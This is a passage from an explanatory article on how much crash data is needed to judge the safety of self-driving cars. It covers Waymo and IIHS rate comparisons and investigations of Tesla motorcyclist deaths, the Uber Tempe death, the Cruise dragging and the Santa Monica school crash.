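| Cyclists | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 | 0–1.46 |
| Motorcyclists | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 | 0–1.46 |

The overall result is firm because its interval is narrow and far below 1. In IIHS's announcement of the study, IIHS president David Harkey reasonably concluded that on a limited scale the driverless cars are safer than human drivers. But the intervals for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all include 1, so we can't tell from this study alone whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers for any of these groups.

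The last column shows why. Human drivers would have had only two or three police-reported crashes with motorcyclists in 50 million miles. Even if Waymo had had none, its interval would have reached 1.46, so it could not have demonstrated an improvement for motorcyclists over that distance. The same applies to cyclists. Nearly all of the 64 crashes that make the overall result so clear are collisions with other vehicles, which add no information about how the cars behave around bicycles.

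The size of the true difference also matters. With a benchmark like Waymo's for motorcyclists, about 0.16 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would need roughly the following distances before its interval lay below 1:

| Fleet's observed rate ratio | Expected human crashes needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no crashes) | 3.7 | 23 million |
| 0.5 | 16 | 100 million |
| 0.8 | 95 | 600 million |

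A company could therefore operate for years in one or two cities without being able to prove that its system halves the risk to motorcyclists. A moderate increase in risk could go undetected for just as long.

The published IIHS intervals match a common log-scale approximation, which isn't very accurate with only one or three crashes. The exact Poisson intervals, again with the benchmark held fixed, are 0.01–1.32 for pedestrians, 0.25–3.48 for cyclists and 0.01–2.20 for motorcyclists. These are a little lower at both ends, but the conclusion is the same.

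Each group result also depends on the researchers' judgement of individual crashes. Across all companies, they found 39 incidents in which an automated vehicle touched a pedestrian, and judged that people would not have reported 33 of them. If they had counted one more Waymo incident, the company's pedestrian ratio would have doubled to 0.47. They calculated no rate ratio for riders of electric scooters and similar devices, because police data don't identify them.

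### Why the two sources differ on cyclists

For pedestrians and motorcyclists, the IIHS intervals contain Waymo's own estimates, so the two sources are consistent, as far as these intervals can show. For cyclists, Waymo's interval of 0.06–0.26 lies entirely below the published IIHS interval of 0.38–3.69, a difference that needs explanation.

The difference comes mainly from the human benchmarks.

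| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars (own data) | Waymo's cars (IIHS) | Human drivers (Waymo's benchmark) | Human drivers (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.026 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Cyclists | 0.033 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Motorcyclists | 0.029 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The two figures for Waymo's cars are compatible. At Waymo's own rate for cyclists, its cars would be expected to have 1.7 injury crashes in 50 million miles, and chance alone would produce three or more about a quarter of the time. The IIHS count can also include crashes without injuries. Teoh and colleagues add that companies had to report any crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, so the federal data include very minor crashes that human drivers would probably never report.

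The human rates differ far more, with Waymo's benchmark nearly five times the IIHS rate for cyclists, four times for pedestrians and three times for motorcyclists. As with injury crashes overall, the gap probably comes mostly from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes and its reweighting to dense streets, where people also walk and cycle more.

A harsher test is to apply the IIHS human rates to Waymo's full 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would then have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 each with cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's counts of 7, 9 and 8 injury crashes would give these ratios:

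- pedestrians: 0.31 (0.12–0.63)
- cyclists: 0.66 (0.30–1.25)
- motorcyclists: 0.58 (0.25–1.15)

On this test, the evidence of a benefit holds only for pedestrians. But the test is unfair to Waymo because it compares every injury crash the company knows of with only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to police, and because it assumes that Waymo's cars meet no more cyclists than the average suburban driver does. Correcting only for unreported crashes, with the usual multiplier of 1.47, gives ratios of 0.45 (0.20–0.85) for cyclists and 0.40 (0.17–0.78) for motorcyclists.

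The conclusion that Waymo injures fewer cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers do is therefore fairly well supported. The exact reductions of 86% and 82% are less certain because they depend on a benchmark that nobody has measured directly for these groups.

In the IIHS study, researchers judged the automated vehicle to be the main or possible main contributor in 3 of the 5 police-reportable crashes with cyclists, 2 of the 6 with pedestrians and none of the 5 with motorcyclists. These counts cover all the companies and include cars with safety drivers. The numbers are very small, but they are a reason to look closely at crashes with cyclists even where the rate is low.

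### Serious injuries

Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category, which includes deaths, excludes the milder injuries counted in the comparisons above, but very few crashes remain. The company's percentages imply three through June 2026, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with about 58 expected. The rate ratio is 0.05, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.15.

Waymo's website doesn't show whether those three crashes hurt pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or people in cars, but the company's downloadable list of crashes does. Readers can filter the list for serious injuries and check the column for crash type to see who was involved in each.

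For motorcyclists the answer would matter a great deal. About a tenth of US road deaths are motorcyclists killed in crashes with another vehicle. If the same share applied to the 58 serious crashes, human drivers would have had about 6 with motorcyclists. The possible results are then:

| Waymo's serious crashes with motorcyclists | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–0.61 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00–0.93 |
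| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04–1.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10–1.46 |

Waymo's record could show a lower risk of serious injury for motorcyclists only if at most one of the three crashes involved a motorcyclist. The overall reduction would be 95% in every row.

### Deaths and the rule of three

A fleet with a high death rate can, by luck, drive a long way without killing anyone. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn reaches 3.0. So after *n* miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

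For a count of zero, the rule of three uses 3.0, while the tables above use 3.7. The values differ because the tables' two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule gives only an upper limit and allows the full 5% there.

Turned around, the rule gives the distance needed to claim parity with human drivers:

miles without a death = 3 / human rate per mile

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles in Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 136 million miles.

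This requirement is probably a little low for a passenger car, because the 4,895 vehicles include motorcycles and trucks. If those accounted for a tenth of the fatal involvements but only a small share of the miles, the requirement would rise to about 151 million miles.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. This is weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, because average human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

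Waymo has since driven twice the 136 million miles, but not without deaths. It had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, neither of which it directly caused. Each fatal crash raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to claim parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, so it's uncertain which row applies for June 2026. Its total was three serious-or-worse crashes, so it had probably been in no more than three fatal ones, unless a police report was still outstanding. With two fatal crashes, its 271.3 million miles fall just short of the distance needed, and with three it would need about 80 million more miles. Passing the test would show only that its cars are in fatal crashes no more often than the average driver.

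### Where the mileage estimates came from

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, applied this reasoning to automated vehicles. It examined whether test driving could demonstrate that the vehicles were safe. It started from the 32,719 US road deaths of 2013, which over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving gave a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For that rate, the rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported as the study's central figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

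In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That was right for deaths, and it is still right for small improvements of any kind. But a large enough reduction in injury crashes can be detected over far fewer miles. Human drivers have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles at Waymo's benchmark rate, and a fleet with Waymo's record would have about 7.

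The website Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have divided fatal crashes by miles, not deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This change raised the figure from 275 million miles to 291 million. However, the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, which is higher than the number of crashes, best matches a fleet's own count. The IIHS data lead to 136 million miles instead of 275 million because they are used to count vehicles and because risk is higher on city streets than on freeways.

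Showing that a system is better than human drivers takes far more miles than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), published by SAE International, reports RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% lower death rate would take 5 billion miles. The paper criticises this estimate, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when deaths are few. It proposes upper confidence limits for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, the same approach as in the table of fatal crashes above. With exact Poisson limits, RAND's estimate would be about 6.4 billion miles.

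### Miles needed for each type of road user

The same rule requires many more miles when applied to one group at a time, because each group's deaths are rarer per mile of traffic than road deaths overall. The table uses US death rates for 2024. The last column assumes 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo reported after 170 million miles.

| Deaths counted | US traffic miles per death | Miles without a death needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
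|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 465 million | 1.4 billion | 7 years |
| Motorcyclists in crashes with another vehicle | 860 million | 2.6 billion | 12 years |
| Cyclists | 3 billion | 9 billion | 43 years |

A growing fleet would get there sooner, and several fleets could pool their miles if their systems were similar enough to treat as one.

The motorcyclist row excludes riders who crashed alone but includes those who collided with trucks and buses, although the rate needed is for passenger vehicles only. Passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles, according to Teoh and colleagues. If they also accounted for 90% of the fatal collisions with motorcycles, the requirement would stay at 2.6 billion miles. If they accounted for 75%, it would be 3.1 billion.

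Location, however, lowers the required distance, because fatal crashes are more frequent on city streets than on the average US road. If a tenth of the 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles in Waymo's cities killed a motorcyclist in a collision with another vehicle, in line with the national share of deaths, the requirement would be about 1.4 billion miles. A reasonable range is therefore 1.4 to 3.1 billion miles, or 10 to 23 times the distance needed for all road users together.

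Those distances assume that no motorcyclist dies in a crash with one of the fleet's cars, whoever is at fault. A single death would raise the required distance from 2.6 billion miles to 4.1 billion.

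## Investigating crashes with motorcyclists

A fleet may need to drive more than a billion miles before anyone can compare its motorcyclist death rate with that of human drivers. Investigators can find a fault much sooner by studying individual crashes, provided they can establish what the system, the driver and the rider each did.

In the US, an investigation usually starts with the crash list that NHTSA publishes under its Standing General Order. Each entry gives the month, city, vehicle, speed and type of crash partner, which is often enough to match it to a local news report. The police file may include details that the company withheld from the list.

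### Four deaths in which a Tesla hit a motorcycle from behind

Three of the deaths happened at night in the summer of 2022. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 July, a Tesla Model Y hit a Yamaha motorcycle in the carpool lane of a freeway in Riverside, California, and the rider died at the scene. A month later, Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the highway patrol was still investigating whether Autopilot had been on.

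At 1:09 a.m. on 24 July, a Model 3 hit the back of Landon Embry's Harley-Davidson in the carpool lane of Interstate 15 near Draper, Utah. Police said the driver had not seen Embry, who was 34. The driver told them that Autopilot was on, according to RevZilla's *Federal officials investigating two recent crashes involving Teslas that killed motorcyclists* (2022). Claims Journal's *Tesla Sued by Family of Motorcyclist Killed in Autopilot Crash* (2024) reports that Embry's family alleges in its lawsuit that the car was traveling at 75 to 80 mph and that the driver was "tired".

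The third rider, Ingrid Noon, died in Boca Raton, Florida, at about 2 a.m. on 26 August, when a Model 3 hit her Kawasaki from behind. Police said the Tesla's driver was impaired. NHTSA investigated the crash because it suspected that Autopilot was on.

The fourth death happened in daylight and at low speed. On the afternoon of 19 April 2024, a 2022 Model S hit Jeffrey Nissen, 28, on State Route 522 in Monroe, Washington, as he rode home from work. He ended up under the car and died at the scene. MPR News (2025) described the crash using state patrol records obtained by National Public Radio. The driver had switched on FSD about two minutes before the crash and told police his phone had distracted him.

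The state patrol's data show that the car detected no hands on the steering wheel at 3:41 p.m. and sounded a warning. The driver also pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control's speed, and the car warned him again. He told a trooper that he heard a bang as the car "lurched forward" (Fortune, 2024). If his foot was still on the pedal at impact, he may have kept the system from braking. Otherwise, the software accelerated the car into a motorcycle directly ahead in daylight.

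The evidence that a system was on is much stronger for the Washington crash than for the Utah crash. In Utah it came from the driver, who could have been mistaken or looking for an excuse. ABC News' *US road safety agency will look into fatal crash near Seattle* reported that police in Washington read the car's event data recorder. According to the arrest document, the car was in "Autopilot mode", but the recorder data showed that it was using FSD. A tally based on early police statements would have listed this crash under the wrong system.

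### What five deaths show without mileage

In spring 2025, the online post *TL;DR* summarised an analysis that counted at least five motorcyclists killed in crashes with Teslas using Autopilot or FSD. Most were rear-end crashes. The analysts matched heavily redacted federal entries to news stories and police documents. They found no motorcyclist deaths for other manufacturers over the same period.

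That last finding doesn't show that other manufacturers' systems are safer. They may have covered far fewer miles, and their makers may have learned of fewer crashes.

The federal data don't include the mileage needed to turn five deaths into a rate, but we can calculate the break-even distance, at which five deaths would match the US average. US traffic kills about one motorcyclist in a collision with another vehicle every 860 million miles, or five every 4.3 billion miles. The exact Poisson interval for a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7, so the break-even distance could be anywhere from 1.4 to 10 billion miles.

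Between mid-2021, when reporting began, and spring 2025, Tesla drivers probably covered more than 4.3 billion miles using Autopilot or FSD. They covered 1.9 billion miles in North America using FSD alone in the first ten months of 2025. So five deaths are no evidence that Teslas using these systems killed motorcyclists more often per mile than average traffic did. They aren't good evidence of a lower rate either, because the count may be incomplete and drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways.

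A comparison limited to rear-end crashes looks worse for Tesla. In NHTSA's motorcycle statistics, only about 7% of motorcycles in fatal two-vehicle crashes take the main impact at the rear. At that share, US traffic kills a rider this way about once every 12 billion miles, so the four deaths described above would be expected over roughly 50 billion miles. Tesla drivers are unlikely to have driven that far with the systems on.

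This second comparison is biased against Tesla. Analysts chose to examine rear-end crashes after noticing a cluster of them, which exaggerates any excess. Rear-end crashes also make up a larger share of motorcyclist deaths on freeways, where nobody turns left across oncoming traffic. The result is still a good reason to look for a fault specific to approaching motorcycles from behind, even if the overall death rate is ordinary.

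### Proposed causes

The evidence is strongest for inattentive supervision. The driver in Washington admitted to it, police in Florida reported that the driver was impaired, and the Utah lawsuit alleges fatigue. Inattention explains why the drivers did not intervene, but not why the system failed to brake. There are several proposed explanations for that failure, and different ones may apply to different crashes.

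Motorcycles are narrow, which can make them harder for vehicles to detect. In IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*, researchers drove five vehicles towards different targets. All five had the top rating in the institute's original test, which used only a car target. They warned of a collision in about nine out of ten trials with the car target, but substantially less often with a motorcycle. David Kidd, one of the researchers, said that a motorcycle's size makes it harder for both cameras and radar to identify, especially at higher speeds.

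Narrowness also makes a motorcycle's distance harder to judge with a camera. Suppose a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view. At 100 metres, a car 1.85 metres wide covers about 27 pixels and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide covers about 12. If software estimates distance from apparent width, an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by about 4 metres for the car and 8 or 9 metres for the motorcycle. These errors carry over to closing speed, which the software has to work out from changes in distance. Real systems should do better than this because they combine many cues over many frames, but distance and speed remain harder to estimate for a motorcycle than for a car.

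At night, a camera may capture little of a motorcycle except its tail light. A car's two tail lights are about 1.5 metres apart, and software can use the gap between them in the image to estimate the car's distance. Some motorcycles have two tail lights close together. If the lights are 20 centimetres apart and 30 metres away, the gap in the image is the same as for a car 225 metres away. Software could also mistake a single tail light for a distant car whose lights have merged in the image.

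This explanation would fit the three deaths in 2022, which all happened in the dark. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a system could avoid the mistake by using the light's position in the image, because a low light appears well below the horizon when it is close. The explanation also can't account for Nissen's death, which happened in daylight.

Another possible cause is the way some systems treat stationary objects. Radar detects signs, bridges and parked cars as well as traffic. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so engineers have often made systems ignore objects that aren't moving or give them less weight. Such a rule could endanger a rider who has stopped in a queue, but it is a poor explanation for a crash with a motorcycle travelling at freeway speed.

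### How much room a car needs

Closing speed determines how early a car has to react. If the motorcycle ahead keeps a steady speed, the gap needed to avoid hitting it is

gap = *c* × *t* + *c*² / (2*a*)

where *c* is the closing speed, *t* the time before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. The table uses a car at 75 mph, a delay of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

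| Motorcycle's speed | Closing speed | Lost before braking | Lost during braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 15 mph | 10 m | 3 m | 13 m (44 ft) |
| 35 mph | 40 mph | 27 m | 23 m | 50 m (163 ft) |
| Stopped | 75 mph | 50 m | 80 m | 131 m (428 ft) |

If a motorcycle is travelling at close to the speed of traffic, an alert driver or a working system needs only about three car lengths to avoid hitting it. A crash like the one in Utah is therefore more likely to result from a failure to recognise the motorcycle at all than from late braking, unless the rider was moving unusually slowly. If the motorcycle is stopped, a system that does not recognise it until it is 100 metres away may be unable to brake in time.

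### Track tests with motorcycle targets

In *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses* (2026), Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues tested four cars for NHTSA against dummy motorcycles from two manufacturers. A robot steered, and the test driver released the accelerator after the collision warning but did not brake. The table shows the lowest speed at which each car hit the dummy and how often each car hit a dummy that braked ahead of it.

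| Car | Forward sensors | Stationary motorcycle | Motorcycle moving at 12 mph | Both at 31 mph, 40 m apart, motorcycle brakes at 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid | Camera and radar | 50 mph | No contact up to 50 mph | 1 of 20 runs |
| 2024 Subaru Crosstrek | Cameras | 43 mph, and 6 mph in one set-up | No contact up to 50 mph | 0 of 20 |
| 2024 Cadillac Lyriq | Camera and radar | 37 mph, and 6 mph in one run | No contact up to 50 mph | 0 of 8 |
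| 2024 Tesla Model 3 | Cameras | 19 mph | 43 mph | 5 of 5 |

The Tesla performed worst. Approaching at 19 mph, it hit the stationary motorcycle in 7 of 10 runs, although it had braked to less than half that speed. The lack of radar can't fully explain this, because the Subaru also relies on cameras and did much better.

The Tesla's results fit the idea that it responds less well to stationary objects. It avoided a motorcycle moving at 12 mph in every run at closing speeds of up to 25 mph, but often hit a stationary one at a closing speed of 19 mph. The braking test, in which the motorcycle braked at 0.3 g from 31 mph, also fits this idea. The Tesla avoided contact in all eight runs when it followed 12 metres behind, but hit the motorcycle every time from 40 metres behind, at 9 to 24 mph. The greater distance is the harder test because the motorcycle has time to stop completely. A car that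 did not brake would hit it at 31 mph, compared with about 19 mph from the shorter distance.

The Corolla, which had radar, avoided the stationary motorcycle in every run up to 43 mph. But in a few runs with one manufacturer's dummy braking ahead, it hardly braked and hit the dummy at nearly full speed. It avoided the other dummy in the same conditions. Forkenbrock and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two dummies across the study and couldn't explain the individual cases. Passing a test with one dummy is therefore weak evidence that a car will avoid motorcycles of other shapes.

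These tests can't establish what happened in the fatal crashes, because they examined emergency braking alone, without adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD, and took place in daylight. NHTSA also warns readers not to draw conclusions about the safety of the four models. The results do show that emergency braking may not protect a motorcyclist when the driver and the main system have both failed.

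IIHS tests many more models. It says its current evaluation uses a car target, a motorcycle target and a real semitrailer, at 31, 37 and 43 mph. Engineers place the motorcycle in the centre of the lane and also to one side. They record when the warning sounds and how much the car slows.

Results have improved quickly. In April 2024, only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that by February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had earned a good or acceptable rating. More than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far have reached that level, which IIHS now requires for its safety awards. The rating combines all three targets, so buyers who ride, or live with someone who does, should check the motorcycle results separately.

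Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, has included motorcycles in its emergency braking tests since 2023. Its tests also cover a car turning across the path of an oncoming rider, which rear-end crash tests do not. One of the two dummies in the NHTSA study is the target Euro NCAP approved for those tests.

### The US automatic braking rule

In 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. The systems must work at up to 90 mph and, in track tests, avoid hitting pedestrians and vehicles ahead. The vehicle ahead in those tests is a dummy passenger car, so a manufacturer can pass them with a system that has never been tested with a motorcycle.

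Motorcyclists may still benefit, because better sensors and stronger braking could help with every kind of target. On 24 November 2026, however, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, which would delay the benefit. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The Utah crash happened in those conditions.

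The public can comment on the proposal for 60 days after its official publication, and the 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA adopts a change. The industry has also challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. That case was on hold in spring 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

### The Tempe death

On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after hitting a Waymo robotaxi from behind. According to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the empty car was slowing in the right-hand lane at 1:21 a.m., with its turn signal on, to turn into a parking lot, and was yielding to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. It was travelling at 8 mph when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner.

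The rider fell into the next lane, where the driver of a passing car hit him and drove on. The two impacts were less than a second apart, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Boing Boing (2025). Fox 10 Phoenix reported in *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* that police later found the driver, a student at Arizona State University.

A count that ignores blame adds one motorcyclist to a company's total for this death and one for Embry's, although the causes are very different. An attentive driver in the Tesla's position could probably have avoided Embry, whereas in this crash a careful human driver turning into the parking lot would also have slowed down for the pedestrian.

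Crash counts should still include crashes that the automated vehicle didn't cause. Excluding them would require someone to judge each case, often from the company's own account. It would also make the comparison with human drivers uneven, because the human benchmark includes motorcyclists who ran into the back of other people's cars. Counting all crashes regardless of fault also captures those that an automated system provokes without striking anyone first, as long as there is contact. Researchers can then look at fault separately, as Teoh and colleagues did.

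Only one of Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so it is almost certainly the fatal Tempe crash. The data can therefore show a lower risk of serious injury for motorcyclists only if neither of the other two crashes, both in San Francisco, involved a motorcycle.

### Whether braking endangers riders behind

An automated vehicle can put a following motorcyclist at risk by braking harder or less predictably than a human driver would. Suppose a motorcycle is following a car, both at 30 mph, and the rider takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the car slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the rider needs a gap of about 4 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car makes an emergency stop, at 7 metres per second squared, the rider needs about 25 metres. Many riders follow more closely than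 that in city traffic.

Waymo's crash data are compatible with such a problem but don't demonstrate it. Its cars prevent a smaller share of rear-end injury crashes than of other kinds, and other vehicles run into them far more often than the reverse. Both patterns would also appear if the cars braked normally and almost never hit the vehicle in front. The other vehicle in these collisions is also usually a car, whose driver has different sightlines and braking ability from a motorcyclist.

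A direct test would compare how sharply robotaxis and human drivers slow down at the same places, and how often each does so for no visible reason. The published report on the Tempe crash gives the car's speed at impact but not its deceleration in the preceding seconds. The car was signalling a turn and there was a pedestrian, so it had an ordinary reason to slow. There would be little to criticise if it slowed gradually, but if it slowed abruptly, a gentler approach to the turn might have given the rider time to react. The report also omits the motorcycle's speed, which matters just as much.

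### Investigations and lawsuits

NHTSA sent investigators to look into the 2022 deaths. In late April 2024, days after Nissen died, it opened an investigation into whether Tesla's recall of Autopilot had done enough to keep drivers attentive. That summer it began gathering information on the Nissen crash from the police and Tesla.

NHTSA opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025, prompted by owners' complaints, media reports and crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. According to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigation covers about 2.9 million Teslas and concerns traffic violations with FSD on, such as driving through red lights. It does not focus on the detection of motorcycles, so it may end without resolving the cause of the rear-end deaths.

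Police arrested the driver in the Nissen case on suspicion of vehicular homicide. The arrest document cited his inattention and his "putting trust in the machine to drive for him". At the end of July 2024, prosecutors had not charged him and the state patrol's investigation was still open.

Embry's family sued Tesla in a Utah state court in July 2024. They argue that the car's cameras should have identified the motorcycle, and that a prudent driver or an adequate braking system could have avoided it. Tesla also faces a lawsuit over Nissen's death. The claims in these cases are allegations, but the lawsuits could produce evidence that the federal crash list lacks. Plaintiffs can ask a court to order Tesla to hand over video and vehicle logs, which might show whether the software failed to detect the motorcycle, misjudged its distance, or detected it and didn't brake.

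## Investigating crashes with pedestrians and cyclists

Investigators know more about some pedestrian crashes than about any of the motorcycle deaths because they obtained the vehicles' data. The data include speeds and software decisions, timed to a fraction of a second, and reveal faults that a table of crash rates would not show.

### Tempe, 2018: detected but misclassified

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an Uber employee was at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

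| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between the two predictions |
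| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The employee took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never recognized that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, and it discarded her previous positions each time it changed her type. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

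The software's rules for emergencies made the outcome worse. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software did nothing for one second. Uber wanted this delay to prevent violent stops for false alarms, and relied on the employee to act. After that second, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not merely to reduce the impact speed.

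Uber later removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. By a rough calculation, if the SUV had started to brake under the new rules 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39. On Monfort and Mueller's risk curve, that lowers the chance of death from about a third to about 2%.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated what that braking would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

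The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

Uber's crash record gave little warning that its test vehicles might kill a pedestrian. They had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. Another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of them, and the Uber never hit a pedestrian. A count of airbag deployments would also have missed the crash that killed Herzberg, because the SUV's airbags did not deploy.

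### San Francisco, 2023: what the car did after the impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. As part of a review that Cruise commissioned, the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The car was travelling at about 19 mph and had barely begun to brake when it hit her. It stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph before it stopped again.

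Almost no driver could have avoided the first contact, because the woman landed so suddenly in front of the car. But Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have recognized that the collision was serious and would not have driven on. Cruise's engineers had given the software a sensible rule for minor collisions without making sure it could detect a person under the car.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had not shown it the video of the second movement. Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

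A crash-rate table would count one pedestrian injury whether the car stayed still or dragged her. Cruise's first report left out the dragging, so anyone relying on that account would have missed it too. Teoh and colleagues judged severity and fault from companies' accounts, so their method has the same weakness whenever a company leaves out something important.

### Santa Monica, 2026: speed near a hidden child

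At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

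Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation covers about 3,067 vehicles, and NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars observe speed limits around schools and what this car did after the impact. NHTSA's opening document describes the SUV as double-parked, while NTSB found that the vehicles were queuing. The difference matters because a driver should expect children to appear between double-parked cars at a school but may be less wary of an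 ordinary queue. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. It may have been, but the published figures don't prove it, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 30 feet by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 metres per second squared. The vehicle's log will show whether it was speeding in the school zone.

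### How a simulated human driver is built

Waymo's 14 mph figure comes from a counterfactual simulation, which replays a real event with one element changed. Here the computer replaces the robotaxi's driving with a model of a human driver. Waymo's announcement doesn't name the model, but Waymo's established one is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how the company uses it. Applied to a crash like the one in Santa Monica, the method works roughly as follows:

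1. Reconstruct the positions and speeds of everyone involved.
2. Put the model driver in the robotaxi's place, at the same speed.
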